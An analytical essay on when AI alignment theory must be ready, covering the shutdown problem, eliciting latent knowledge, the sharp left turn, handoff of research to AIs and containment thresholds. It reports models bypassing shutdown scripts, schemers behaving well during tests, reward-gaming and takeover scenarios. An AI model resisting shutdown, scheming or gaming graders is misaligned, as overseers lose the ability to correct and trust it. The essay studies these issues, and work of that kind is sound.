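# Which deadline alignment theory has to meet

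## The argument that alignment theory will come too late

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that their developers or users intend. Most people who work on it run experiments in which they train models, test them, look inside them and change them. A smaller group works on alignment theory, the conceptual and mathematical study of what it means for an AI to be aligned and how anyone could be assured that it is. Researchers in one branch, agent foundations, look for the right mathematical description of agents in general, whatever they are made of.

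The most common objection to alignment theory is that it will come too late, because theoretical results take decades to reach practice and powerful AI is a few years away. Whether that is a good reason to stop doing theory depends on what the theory has to come before.

### What alignment theorists work on

One question in alignment theory is whether an AI would let people switch it off. Nate Soares and colleagues raised it in 2015 as part of corrigibility, a wider property that also includes not deceiving the programmers and repairing safety measures that break. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a leading narrower version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

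Thornley models the agent as a set of preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a range of possible futures with a probability attached to each. He assumes six conditions, including that the preferences are transitive, that the agent plans by reasoning backwards from its later choices, and that it does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button. From these he proves that an agent will reliably act to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it has the opposite preference. Either preference therefore breaks the specification.

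Experimenters have tested the same question on existing models. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose study Thorstad reviews, gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three of them (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) bypassed the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Instructing the models to comply cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team then found that telling three leading models how to shut themselves down eliminated the behaviour entirely.

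Those findings concern particular models and wordings, and may not carry over to the next generation of models. Thornley's theorem covers any agent that meets his six conditions, at any level of ability, but it does not show whether a real system meets them. Thorstad also doubts that it shows shutdown to be difficult in the cases that would matter most. He points out that his dog would rather eat something foul on a walk than leave it, but still drops it when asked. An agent's preferences can change once someone has made a request.

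Another problem, called eliciting latent knowledge, is how to get an honest answer from a system that knows more than the person asking. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so the developers can check answers about those. Nobody measured the sunshine, so no feedback can depend directly on whether the AI told the truth about it. This training might produce an AI that reports what it believes, but it might equally produce one that gives whatever answer its evaluators would mark as true. The two behave alike as long as the evaluators are right. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce the honest AI, even if all the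 feedback during training is correct.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two agents that have learned to predict the same environment can be sure of translating each other's concepts. They give conditions that guarantee one agent's internal variables are a function of the other's, and show that the guarantee still holds when those conditions are only approximately met. Their practical worry is that an instruction in human concepts might correspond to nothing inside the AI that receives it.

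Outsiders often ask theorists what experiments they plan. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair answers that he cannot experiment on powerful agents because they do not exist, and that existing models do not display the phenomenon he wants to understand. He says he already has enough information about agents but does not understand it. A commenter on the essay objects that people and current models are both agents to some degree and are easy to observe. The commenter sees little reason to rely on a theory for later systems if it applies to neither.

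### The lag argument

The lag of a piece of theory is the time from the idea to its use in building or judging real systems. Its deadline is the event before which it must be usable if it is to help. The lag argument is that alignment theory will not be usable before its deadline because its lag is too long.

1. Alignment theory takes L years to reach use.
2. The deadline is T years away.
3. L is greater than T.
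4. So theory begun now will arrive too late, and effort belongs elsewhere.

The three premises above support the conclusion only if unfinished theory is worth little and the people and money now in theory would do more good in other work. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, rejects the first assumption, arguing that AI researchers could pick up half-finished work. In a reply, the alignment researcher Charbel-Raphaël defended the second. He argued that if only months or a few years remain, every hour spent on deep theory is taken from monitoring, interpretability and governance. He guessed, without offering a calculation, that short timelines make long-horizon research ten times less useful. Even a tenfold cut would not make theory worthless, since a tenth of a large value can still justify a small field.

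The lag L was twelve years for the stored-program computer, for example. In 1936 Alan Turing published a description of an abstract machine that holds its program in memory as symbols, so that a single machine can do the work of any other if it has the right program. The first electronic general-purpose computer to work this way was the Manchester "Baby". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing* (2000), it performed its first calculation on 21 June 1948 with a program of seventeen instructions.

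Little of that delay came from the mathematics. The machine needed fast electronic switching, which the engineer Thomas Flowers was developing for telephone exchanges in the 1930s, and people who understood both the switching and the logic. Max Newman, the mathematician whose lecture had started Turing on the problem, tried during the war to interest Flowers in the 1936 paper, but Flowers said later that he "didn't really understand much of it". Turing could not start work on building a computer until the fighting in Europe ended in 1945, and Newman's laboratory at Manchester had one running about three years later. The length of the delay depends on what counts as use. It would be fifteen years if measured to February 1951, when the commercial version of the Manchester machine reached its first customer.

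Altair takes Turing's paper as a model for his own field, which is a somewhat favorable comparison. The commenter on his essay points out that computation may be unusually well suited to formal treatment. The twelve-year lag also comes from a theory that succeeded, since theories that never found a use have no lag to record.

### Yudkowsky's pessimism and Manheim's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that time is too short, helped create the field. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and from 2013 the institute concentrated on agent foundations (MIRI, 2024). In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that AI had taken more than 60 years to get from its first proposals to its current abilities. He argued that making superhuman intelligence safe, in the minimal sense of not killing everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long,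 or about 30 years. He added that researchers could not learn from a failed first attempt because nobody would survive it. He based his estimate on the comparison with AI's own history rather than on a list of unsolved problems.

MIRI reached a similar view of its own research. In January 2024 it reported that it had grown more pessimistic about technical alignment work succeeding in time without policy to give the field longer. By December, MIRI (2024) was calling an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely without an international effort by governments to suspend frontier AI research. The lag argument concludes that effort should go elsewhere, but people differ on where. Charbel-Raphaël would move it to work on current systems and to governance. MIRI moved its own effort towards lengthening T, and if governments did stop AI development for long enough, theory would regain its value.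 Yudkowsky and Soares would use that time to raise human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

Some who share MIRI's interest in theory dispute the first premise. One reader, commenting on the strategy update, argues that perhaps ten to twenty people have ever tried original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions, and that conceptual advances such as Einstein's often arrive suddenly after long confusion. The reader thinks a solution within ten years is possible. The small number of attempts does make slow progress so far weaker evidence about future progress, but it gives no reason to expect a breakthrough by any given date.

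David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, replied to Yudkowsky in 2023 that writing off foundational work was at best premature. He argued partly that foundations help near-term work. Many experimental safety programmes investigate problems that theorists identified years earlier, and foundational arguments have entered policy discussions. Research on shutdown partly supports him. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on turning any run of an AI agent into a shutdown test, cites both the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues and Thornley's work. But a citation is weak evidence that the experimenters needed the theory, and if they did, the dates suggest a lag of about a decade between theory and experiment.

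Manheim also argued that timelines are uncertain, and that insisting on a full technical solution within a few years assumes policy and governance will fail in the meantime. He added that short timelines lower the odds for every approach, while longer ones favour fundamental research in particular. This part of the defence weakens as time passes, and he wrote it three years ago.

Manheim also argued that aligning human-level AI is not the same as aligning superintelligence. He thought regulation, limited deployment and human oversight could keep human-level systems in check for a period, optimistically a decade or two. He expected such methods to fail against much stronger systems, and thought those would require foundational work. He repeated the point in a 2025 comment on Nesov's essay, adding that superintelligence could be a long way off even if something close to human-level AI came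 soon.

Manheim conceded that agent foundations was unlikely to lead directly to safety within a few years, and that it would be foolish to neglect work the coming decade depends on. But he argued that the two kinds of work don't compete much, because money was not the main constraint on language-model safety and people suited to mathematics would not all do as well at machine learning. Charbel-Raphaël, who argued for moving effort away from theory, assumed more or less the opposite. They disagree partly about how good theorists would be at experimental work, which neither man measured.

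### Three possible deadlines

If Manheim is right to separate human-level AI from superintelligence, the second premise of the lag argument is incomplete, because it gives a number of years without specifying the event they lead up to. People who argue about short timelines have had different events in mind. In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across most kinds of work, and got a median of nine years and a mean of 14.6. Yudkowsky, in TIME, set aside "human-competitive" AI and named smarter-than-human AI as the event that matters. Nesov is concerned with the arrival of AI systems that can take over alignment research. Comparing Yudkowsky's thirty years with the nine in MIRI's poll therefore sets the time needed to make superhuman systems safe against the time left before human-level AI.

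| Event | What theory must deliver by then | Who must be able to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI: AI that matches top human experts at the work in question, in this case research | Guidance on how to train such systems and which failures to guard against | The engineers who train them |
| Handoff: humans give AI systems trust, decisions or both, chiefly over AI research and safety | Grounds for judging whether those systems deserve it | The people who decide on the handoff, and anyone who checks their decision |
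| Superintelligence: AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work | An account of alignment that holds when humans can no longer check the system's work | Whoever builds it, perhaps AI systems under some human supervision |

The gaps between these events could be years or weeks, and a reckless developer might hand research over to its systems before they were capable of doing it. The last column matters because people can't use a correct theorem if they don't know how to apply it, as when Flowers had the electronics but could not follow the paper.

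Theory can also serve two purposes, which have different deadlines. One is to show developers how to build a system. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes giving an agent a small set of safety values, including a willingness to shut down, instead of the whole of human morality. Its theorems bound the probability that the agent violates any of its safety criteria, provided that it has learned each value to within a small error and plans nearly optimally. Developers can use such a design only if they have it before they train the system.

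Other theory helps people judge a system that already exists. The result by Friedl and colleagues concerns training, but it also implies that good answers to questions humans can check do not distinguish an honest system from one that predicts its evaluators' verdicts. Anyone deciding whether to trust an AI's reports therefore needs other evidence, perhaps from the system's internal workings. Scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues aims that its developers did not intend, raises the same problem, because a schemer has every reason to behave well during tests.

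Theory for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy is needed only when someone has to decide whether to trust it, which may be long after training. Until then, developers can try to keep the system controllable, meaning that it cannot cause a catastrophe under the precautions in force, whatever its aims. If humans hand alignment research over to AIs, they could need theory for judging before they need to know how to build an aligned superintelligence. They would need good grounds for trusting the AIs, but working out how to build one would be part of the research they delegated.

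## The earliest deadline: before human-level AI

Some researchers think it would be too late to leave the question of how to align AI to AIs themselves. They want the theory ready before anyone builds human-level AI, and they have three arguments for this. The design argument is that theory has to shape how people build a system, so it must exist before they design one. The jump argument is that AI ability may rise so abruptly that human-level AI and superintelligence arrive almost together. The danger argument is that human-level systems could take over without becoming any smarter, if enough copies ran fast enough. The same people often hold more than one of these views, but any of them could be wrong while the others are right.

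### The design argument

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that superintelligence will come from a learning algorithm, not yet discovered, that works roughly like the human cortex. He does not expect it to come from large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and agents. Language models get most of their ability from imitating human text, whereas a brain-like system would learn mainly by trying things and receiving rewards. Its designers would have to write the reward function, the rule that determines what it finds rewarding. In humans, innate drives such as hunger and the wish for company play this role.

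In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes uses a story about a designer called Ev to explain why a reward function is hard to choose. Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them a taste for sugar, an aversion to pain and some curiosity, and tests them in Africa at that time, where they do well. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and contraception. The drives she chose suited the options people had during the tests, but people later invented other options. Engineers writing a reward function for an inventive AI would have the same difficulty, and they would need at least a first answer to it before they started training.

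Byrnes's deadline falls earlier than human-level AI. He guesses that once the new approach looks relevant to general AI, reaching superintelligence will take 0 to 30 more person-years of work. The forecast *AI 2027* puts the same stretch at millions of person-years. In calendar time, Byrnes puts it at two years at most, and possibly less than a week. Theory would therefore have to be ready while the approach was still obscure. His estimates are based on his opinions about how the brain works, and nobody can check them until someone builds such a system.

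Meanwhile, developers have built the leading systems without any theory of this kind, by training very large networks on human text and then adjusting them with further training. These systems mostly do what people ask, which surprised Liron Shapira, who hosts a show about AI risk. In his *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026), he said he had expected even simple tasks to push a capable agent towards extreme measures. But Anthropic's coding agent worked for a while, then stopped and waited for the next instruction. So developers do not need a theory of alignment to build something useful and fairly obedient. It is harder to say whether the result is aligned, because Friedl and colleagues proved that good answers to checkable questions do not establish that a system is honest.

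The blueprint for language models already exists, so theory can no longer come before it. But developers keep training new models, and each training run gives them another chance to change what the model learns to pursue, for example by trying something like Nayebi's small set of safety values. Theorists have lost the chance to argue for a different kind of system, perhaps one that is easier to reason about, before the industry committed to this one.

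The design argument still applies in full to a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet. In mid-2025 Byrnes put general AI "probably 5–25 years" away, and added that nobody really knows. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues that even if AI needs a new paradigm, that paradigm may not be far off. The essay lists the advances that led to current models, including the transformer architecture in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. If one more advance of that size would be enough to reach human-level AI, theorists could have only a few years.

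Byrnes also expects people to find the new algorithm, with language models helping about as much as a search engine does. That has become harder to believe. In 2025 he gave the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that can stay unsolved despite a large prize. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) now lists among recent advances in AI a reported formalisation of a generalised version of the hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Systems that can do such work might also find a new learning algorithm, and the design deadline would then come sooner than it would at the pace of human research.

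A theorist who works on brain-like AI is also betting that it will be the next paradigm. Byrnes thinks the bet is reasonable because people can study brains now. A result like Thornley's theorem on shutdown doesn't depend on that bet because it covers any agent that meets its conditions, but this generality also makes it less useful to engineers building a system.

### The jump argument

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", when a team trains an AI that generalises far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He thinks the AI will then be able to threaten the whole world more or less alone. He expects the good behaviour the team had seen to prove shallow and fail at the same moment.

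He reasons from human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who spread their genes, and it produced creatures that enjoyed food and sex. When those creatures became clever enough to understand reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. But their abilities carried over to problems their ancestors had never faced, and they landed on the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

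Soares expects the same of AI because an AI can learn how to think accurately from almost any task. False beliefs lead to failed predictions in both physics and cooking, so training in many different settings pushes a system towards the same good habits of thought. No similar pressure pushes its aims towards those of its developers, because a system could become equally good at physics whether or not it shared their aims.

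Soares imagines a company that trains its AI in games and simulations. The AI follows objectives written in English, lets designated operators remove it from a game, and answers moral questions well, so the company concludes that alignment is easy. After the turn, the AI's skill at reasoning carries over to the real world, but its willingness to be switched off does not, because a system with almost any aim can pursue it better by staying on. He stresses that none of this requires an AI that rewrites itself, since humans surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

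In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares doubted that tools for reading an AI's knowledge would rescue the company. The AI might invent concepts that the tools can't interpret. Its new abilities might also come from things it had worked out for itself, much as human technology built up in books rather than in genes. Those abilities would then be hard to correct with further training. He thought Wentworth's early work on shared concepts was at least aimed at this problem, but he doubted it would succeed.

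The jump argument requires both that ability rises abruptly and that alignment fails when it does. If alignment kept pace with ability, nobody would need a complete theory in advance. If alignment tended to fail but ability rose slowly, researchers could learn from the failures in weaker systems. Only the combination leaves no time to work with human-level systems before superintelligence arrives.

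In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it learns dies with it, and only a slight change in the gene pool remains. Humans escaped this limit when they began to pass on large amounts of knowledge. Language models already learn from humanity's written record, so they have no comparable limit to escape.

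Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. But he thinks Pope explains only how ideas get passed on, while progress in science also depends on people who can tell which ideas make sense and build on the good ones. In early 2025, Byrnes thought that released models could not yet do this on their own to any significant degree, and that an AI able to do it would go far beyond existing human knowledge. Even so, he would bet on a transition "more gradual than literally a single run", perhaps over a couple of years.

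Pope also disputes the claim that alignment will fail. In a passage quoted in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he expects alignment techniques to keep working through most sudden gains in ability. Another critic, Beren Millidge, argues that alignment should generalise further than ability does, because people usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. To illustrate their view, Byrnes says that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI that had absorbed human preferences could likewise apply them to things that no human can yet do. Byrnes is less sure that those preferences would last once the AI had repeatedly revised its understanding of the world.

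Events since 2022 give some evidence about the speed of progress, but they are hard to compare with Soares's prediction. He said that good answers to moral questions would not change his mind. He might change it if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, but he did not specify the levels and only hoped to recognise them. Proving famous conjectures seems a fair candidate for such a level, and no AI has taken over the world since 2022.

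Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) offers more direct evidence. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a person, and people who extrapolate its chart expect that by 2027 AIs will handle tasks that would take a person several years. Naam compared such forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and found that the real tasks were messier and much shorter. At an 80% success rate, the length of the tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either the extrapolations or *AI 2027* predicted. This is evidence against the fastest forecasts, but it is weaker evidence against a jump, which would be a break in the trend, and almost no evidence about an algorithm that nobody has invented.

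The evidence on whether alignment keeps up with ability is mixed, even for a single model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted, a weakness he had thought was in the past. He also finds it very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will reward. Yet he cites a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which Astra scored 37.6% on alignment, against 9.3% for the previous best model. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where Astra asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data.

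Superintelligence could also follow human-level AI quickly without any sudden leap. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Theorists would have little time in that case too, but they could study increasingly capable systems along the way. In Soares's account, however, the systems they could study safely would not yet show the problem.

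### The danger argument

A single AI that matches a top biologist at biology is roughly as dangerous as a top biologist. The world-threatening system that Soares describes is far more capable, because it has mastered several sciences at once. Anyone who thinks human-level AI could take over therefore has to explain what would be added by running many copies of it, faster than a human thinks.

Human-level AI systems could contribute a lot, because a developer can run as many copies of a trained system as it has chips for. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level systems working at human speed. Copies could also pool what they learned. To illustrate superintelligence, he asks readers to picture a million enhanced, sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann in constant contact. By that description, a large enough population of very able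 human-level systems would begin to resemble a superintelligence.

But more copies do not help with every weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested the visual perception of eight models on 2,876 questions, with three attempts per question. Before an update for GPT-6 Astra, there were 461 questions (16%) that no model ever got right, including 62% of the counting questions. Copies of the same model are even more alike than eight different models, so a vote among them would not correct a mistake they all make. To take over, the copies would also have to coordinate without anyone stopping them, then keep power stations and chip factories running. Byrnes said in early 2026 that he thought language models would be unable to wipe out humans and run the world by themselves. But he allowed that they might keep people alive to do the work, so his view is not much of a guarantee against a takeover.

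If the danger comes from having many human-level systems, the deadline comes when many copies can act with little supervision, not when the first one is built. A developer could keep one system in a closed laboratory for months before running a million copies with internet access. Developers can delay the dangerous point by keeping their systems controllable, at least until somebody steals a copy. The danger argument gives a good reason to have precautions in place by that point, but it doesn't show that they must come from a finished theory of alignment.

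### Whether "human-level" picks out a date

The design, jump and danger arguments all treat the arrival of human-level AI as a single event. Current models make that hard. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge and gave them to 18 models. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text.

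Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will give four correct answers in a row only about 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for AI than a random sample of easy questions would be. When Kelly and colleagues wrote the original questions in May and June 2026, they kept only those that at least one of five models had failed in four attempts, and preferred failures that would look absurd. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often models make mistakes in ordinary use, but they show that a model can be good enough for research mathematics and still be unreliable at counting mugs. The gap may not last, since Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) reports significant progress on the questions over six months.

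AI appears to be ahead of people at some visual tasks and behind them at others, so even "human-level vision" would not have a clear date. *FlowBench* (2026) tests judgements about how objects are arranged after something has moved. On questions about whether objects are near one another, people were right 71% of the time and GPT-6 Astra was right 86% of the time. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different sets of questions.

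Judgement is harder to measure. Earlier in 2026, in *AI #154*, Mowshowitz wrote that AI clearly had better judgement than the average person. By November he was describing Astra as very intelligent and very unwise. Both can be true, because a model can have better judgement than most people but worse judgement than the people one would want in charge of AI research. A human-level system has to match the latter group. Byrnes argues that mathematics came first because software can confirm with certainty that a formal proof is correct, so developers can train a model on an endless supply of reliably marked attempts. Nobody has an equivalent check for philosophy, military strategy or how to deploy AI safely.

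Suppose AI has reached human level in mathematics but not in judgement. If reaching it in mathematics is enough to count as "human-level AI", the deadline in the lag argument has passed: the time left, T, is zero and all unfinished theory is too late. Yet little of what alignment theory is meant to prevent happened when AI became good at proofs. If AI must instead match experts at everything, T depends on whichever skill comes last, even a minor one such as counting mugs. The question in MIRI's poll covered most kinds of work, so it is unclear whether AI would need human-level judgement to qualify.

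It is more useful to ask which abilities each argument depends on. The danger argument depends on long-term planning, persuasion and reliability over many steps. Poor eyesight probably wouldn't stop a system that acts through computers from taking over, but poor judgement would make a takeover much harder. A system with expert technical skill but poor judgement is dangerous in another way, because it could cause a disaster by accident or at someone's request.

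Uneven progress is also some evidence against the jump argument, in which an AI masters many fields at once. AI improved faster at mathematics than at judgement, which gave researchers capable systems to study. If Byrnes is right about the cause, though, judgement could improve abruptly once somebody found a way to train it without an external check. AI would then improve in many fields at once, and the time researchers have gained from uneven progress could end with little warning.

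Under the design argument, theory has to arrive before developers train the system it is about. Theory about what an AI should do when its instructions are unclear could still influence the first models to match people at judgement, because nobody has trained them yet. Until those models exist, an AI might prove a theorem about shutdown but judge poorly whether a real system meets the theorem's conditions. People would have to judge that themselves, and they could still use theory that arrived after AI had overtaken them at mathematics.

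## The middle deadline: before research is handed to AI systems

In a handoff, humans place their trust in AI systems, let them make decisions, or both. An AI company might let its systems choose which research to pursue, how to train their successors and how to deal with governments. A government could also hand off its decisions, as *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* notes, and so could humanity as a whole.

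People who put the deadline at handoff accept that AI may match the best human researchers before theorists finish. They want the theory ready before anyone relies on AIs for work that humans cannot check.

### Trust-handoff and decision-handoff

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, distinguishes two kinds of handoff in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026). One is a trust-handoff, in which people put AIs in a position to do them serious harm and rely on them not to. He gives the small-scale example of a programmer who has Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write most of a program. Anthropic's security tests indicate that the model could insert a vulnerability without the programmer noticing, but probably wouldn't.

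His large example comes from the scenario *AI 2027*, in which thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 are running across one company's data centres by September 2027. They help with network security and advise the company's leaders, who have asked them to design and align a successor, Agent-5. If Agent-4 only appears loyal, it and its descendants could end up controlling the world.

In a decision-handoff, people let AIs make the decisions, either outright or by approving almost everything the AIs recommend. A programmer does this on a small scale by giving Claude a goal and accepting any code it suggests that isn't obviously absurd. *AI 2027* describes a large-scale case set in July 2028, in which superintelligent systems negotiate a complex treaty with their Chinese counterparts. A human committee could still object, but whenever it has done so before, the AIs have patiently explained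 why it was wrong. Kokotajlo compares the committee to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but studying the vizier is the way to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour.

People can hand off trust without handing off decisions. A charity's board might have a chief executive who would never lie to it or resist dismissal, but whose attitude to risk would lead the charity in a direction the board did not want. An honest and obedient AI could likewise be the wrong one to put in charge of safety strategy. In the reverse case, AIs would make every important decision under controls strict enough to stop them taking over. Kokotajlo finds that hard to imagine, so he expects people to hand off trust before decisions.

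One commenter on Kokotajlo's draft found both ideas vague. Kokotajlo himself says that they are matters of degree and that he treats them as events only to make them easier to discuss. His scale for trust ranges from a single superintelligent agent running the security system to AIs from several companies that watch one another and could take over only if they all colluded. But he also suggests having AIs watch one another as a way of never handing off trust. The commenter pointed out that workers could expropriate the world's shareholders if they all coordinated, yet nobody would naturally say that shareholders have handed trust to workers. The commenter also doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt like handing off trust, and preferred to ask how much oversight remains and how many checks and balances there are.

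Kokotajlo replied that he liked the analogy and that it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms. He denied that the concepts were unfalsifiable, though he wished they were easier to measure. He told another commenter that he wanted the distinction for public debate. If critics say that a plan hands off to AIs too soon, its defenders can answer that humans will still make the important decisions, but that doesn't address the charge that the plan hands off trust.

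The objection makes the deadline harder to date, but a gradual process can still pass a point of no return. A company that gives its AIs slightly more access every week may at some point become unable to take that access back, even if nobody notices at the time. Theory for judging the AIs has to be ready while the company can still act on an unfavorable judgment.

### AI researchers that humans still check

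AIs could do all the research without a handoff of this kind. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), which is AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Humans might still check the work as the AIs produce it and step in when they find a problem. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the stage at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in making sure the research is safe and good.

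He argues that an alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence:

1. An aligned superintelligence could safely do alignment research better than any human, so it would count as an alignment MVP.
2. Some weaker systems would plausibly count as well, and they are no harder to align.
3. So building an alignment MVP is at most as hard as building an aligned superintelligence.
4. An alignment MVP would do better or more efficient alignment research than humans do.
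5. So if humans could work out how to build an aligned superintelligence alone, they could also build an MVP and then finish the job with its help.

Step 3 follows from the first premise alone, because the easiest system that qualifies cannot be harder to build than one particular system that qualifies. The second premise is an assumption, and it allows for an MVP to be easier. Carlsmith thinks it would be much easier, since he expects superintelligence to bring additional problems. He accepts that someone could instead think nearly all the difficulty lies in safely automating expert-level alignment research. The fourth premise also covers AIs that are merely faster than human experts. These AIs would save time, but they probably couldn't solve a problem that human experts could never solve.

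The argument compares difficulty but doesn't consider dates. People would build the MVP first, so theorists gain time only if it needs much less theory than a superintelligence. If it needed nearly as much, they would have to finish nearly all their work by the earlier deadline.

Carlsmith expects that it does. He calls research "conceptual" when people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, not by experiment or by formal methods such as proof. He assumes that building a safe superintelligence will take a lot of this research. For an MVP, he is cautiously optimistic that the main thing missing is much more of the experimental work people already do. He compares this to physics, where engineers might build an AI that does physics research without first making much progress in physics themselves. He adds that humans don't need to understand a superintelligence deeply themselves, because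 they don't need to be the ones who build it.

On this view, humans only have to finish the theory they need to build the AI researcher and to decide whether to use it. The physics comparison supports the claim about building better than the claim about deciding. Experiments will eventually test an AI physicist's predictions, but conceptual work on alignment may have to guide a decision before any experiment can test it. Carlsmith grants that even the case for trusting an MVP is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He also allows that building an MVP might require serious conceptual advances. Humans would have to make those advances before they had an MVP to help, either alone or with weaker AIs.

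### Handing off to the weakest AIs that can do the job

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny consider a full handoff to AIs. The AIs would do virtually all the work of developing more capable and better-aligned successors, make the strategic decisions, and deal with outside threats, such as a reckless rival company. In Kokotajlo's terms, this is almost complete decision-handoff over safety at an AI company. Greenblatt and Stastny write mainly about a developer in a hurry, and say that buying more time for safety work would be much better.

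They would hand off to AIs only slightly more capable than the work requires. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen later named the minimum "Min-H" in an alignment roadmap. The roadmap supplements AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which sets out how governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* appeared in July, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* defines Min-H as the lowest level of general capability at which a handoff could work if the AI were also aligned. Developers may improve particular skills to reach it. The AI must at least be able to automate AI research and continue technical work on safety. A scheming AI can also reach Min-H, so reaching it is not evidence that an AI is trustworthy.

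Greenblatt and Stastny favor staying close to the minimum because they think smarter AIs are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. Developers could also work with weaker AIs under control for a while before relying on them, as long as Min-H is below Max-C, the highest capability at which humans can still contain a misaligned AI.

Weaker AIs might work too slowly. Greenblatt and Stastny answer that AIs at the level of top human experts might already run more than 30 times faster than people. They expect the slow part to be the months that humans spend making the handoff safe. If a job would take human researchers 20 months, AIs that are 20 times faster would finish it in one month, so AIs 500 times faster would save less than a month. But if the job would take humans 20 years, the slower AIs would need a year, unless many copies could share the work. The answer is therefore strongest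 when the remaining work is fairly small or easy to divide. The first AIs could also decide to hand over to smarter ones later, after studying the question for what would be a long time by human standards.

Uneven abilities make Min-H harder to find. If AIs are much worse at conceptual research than at coding, they may be extremely good at AI research by the time they can do the whole job. They might be able to take over before anyone could sensibly hand research to them. Greenblatt and Stastny would therefore put extra effort into training AIs in judgement and conceptual work. They also worry that the job might require learning from scarce information as efficiently as a top expert does. An AI with that ability, and far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, could soon become superhuman in most fields. They guess that the job does not require such efficient learning, but they are not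 confident.

### The basin of good deference

The first AIs to take over research would not have to be perfect if they could improve the alignment and wisdom of their successors. Greenblatt and Stastny say that an AI is in the "basin of good deference" if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the AIs it creates are more so. The term compares the AI to a marble in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom from any starting point inside. In an older version of the idea, which concerned only corrigibility, an AI that was sufficiently willing to accept correction would help people make it more willing. Greenblatt and Stastny add competence because a well-meaning AI could still scale up too fast or trust the wrong successor.

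A simple formula shows what the basin requires. Let *e* be the amount of misalignment in one generation of AIs, and suppose that the next generation has

*e*(next) = *r* × *e* + *c*

where *r* is the factor by which inherited misalignment shrinks or grows, and *c* is the new misalignment that comes with greater ability. If *r* is 0.5 and *c* is 2, a starting value of 20 falls to 12, then 8, then 6, and approaches 4. If *r* is 1.1, the same starting value rises to 24, then 28.4, and keeps rising. Real misalignment is not a single number, and *r* would depend on the AI doing the work, since a schemer would try to preserve its own aims in its successor. Even an honest AI could lose ground if *c* grew with every jump in ability.

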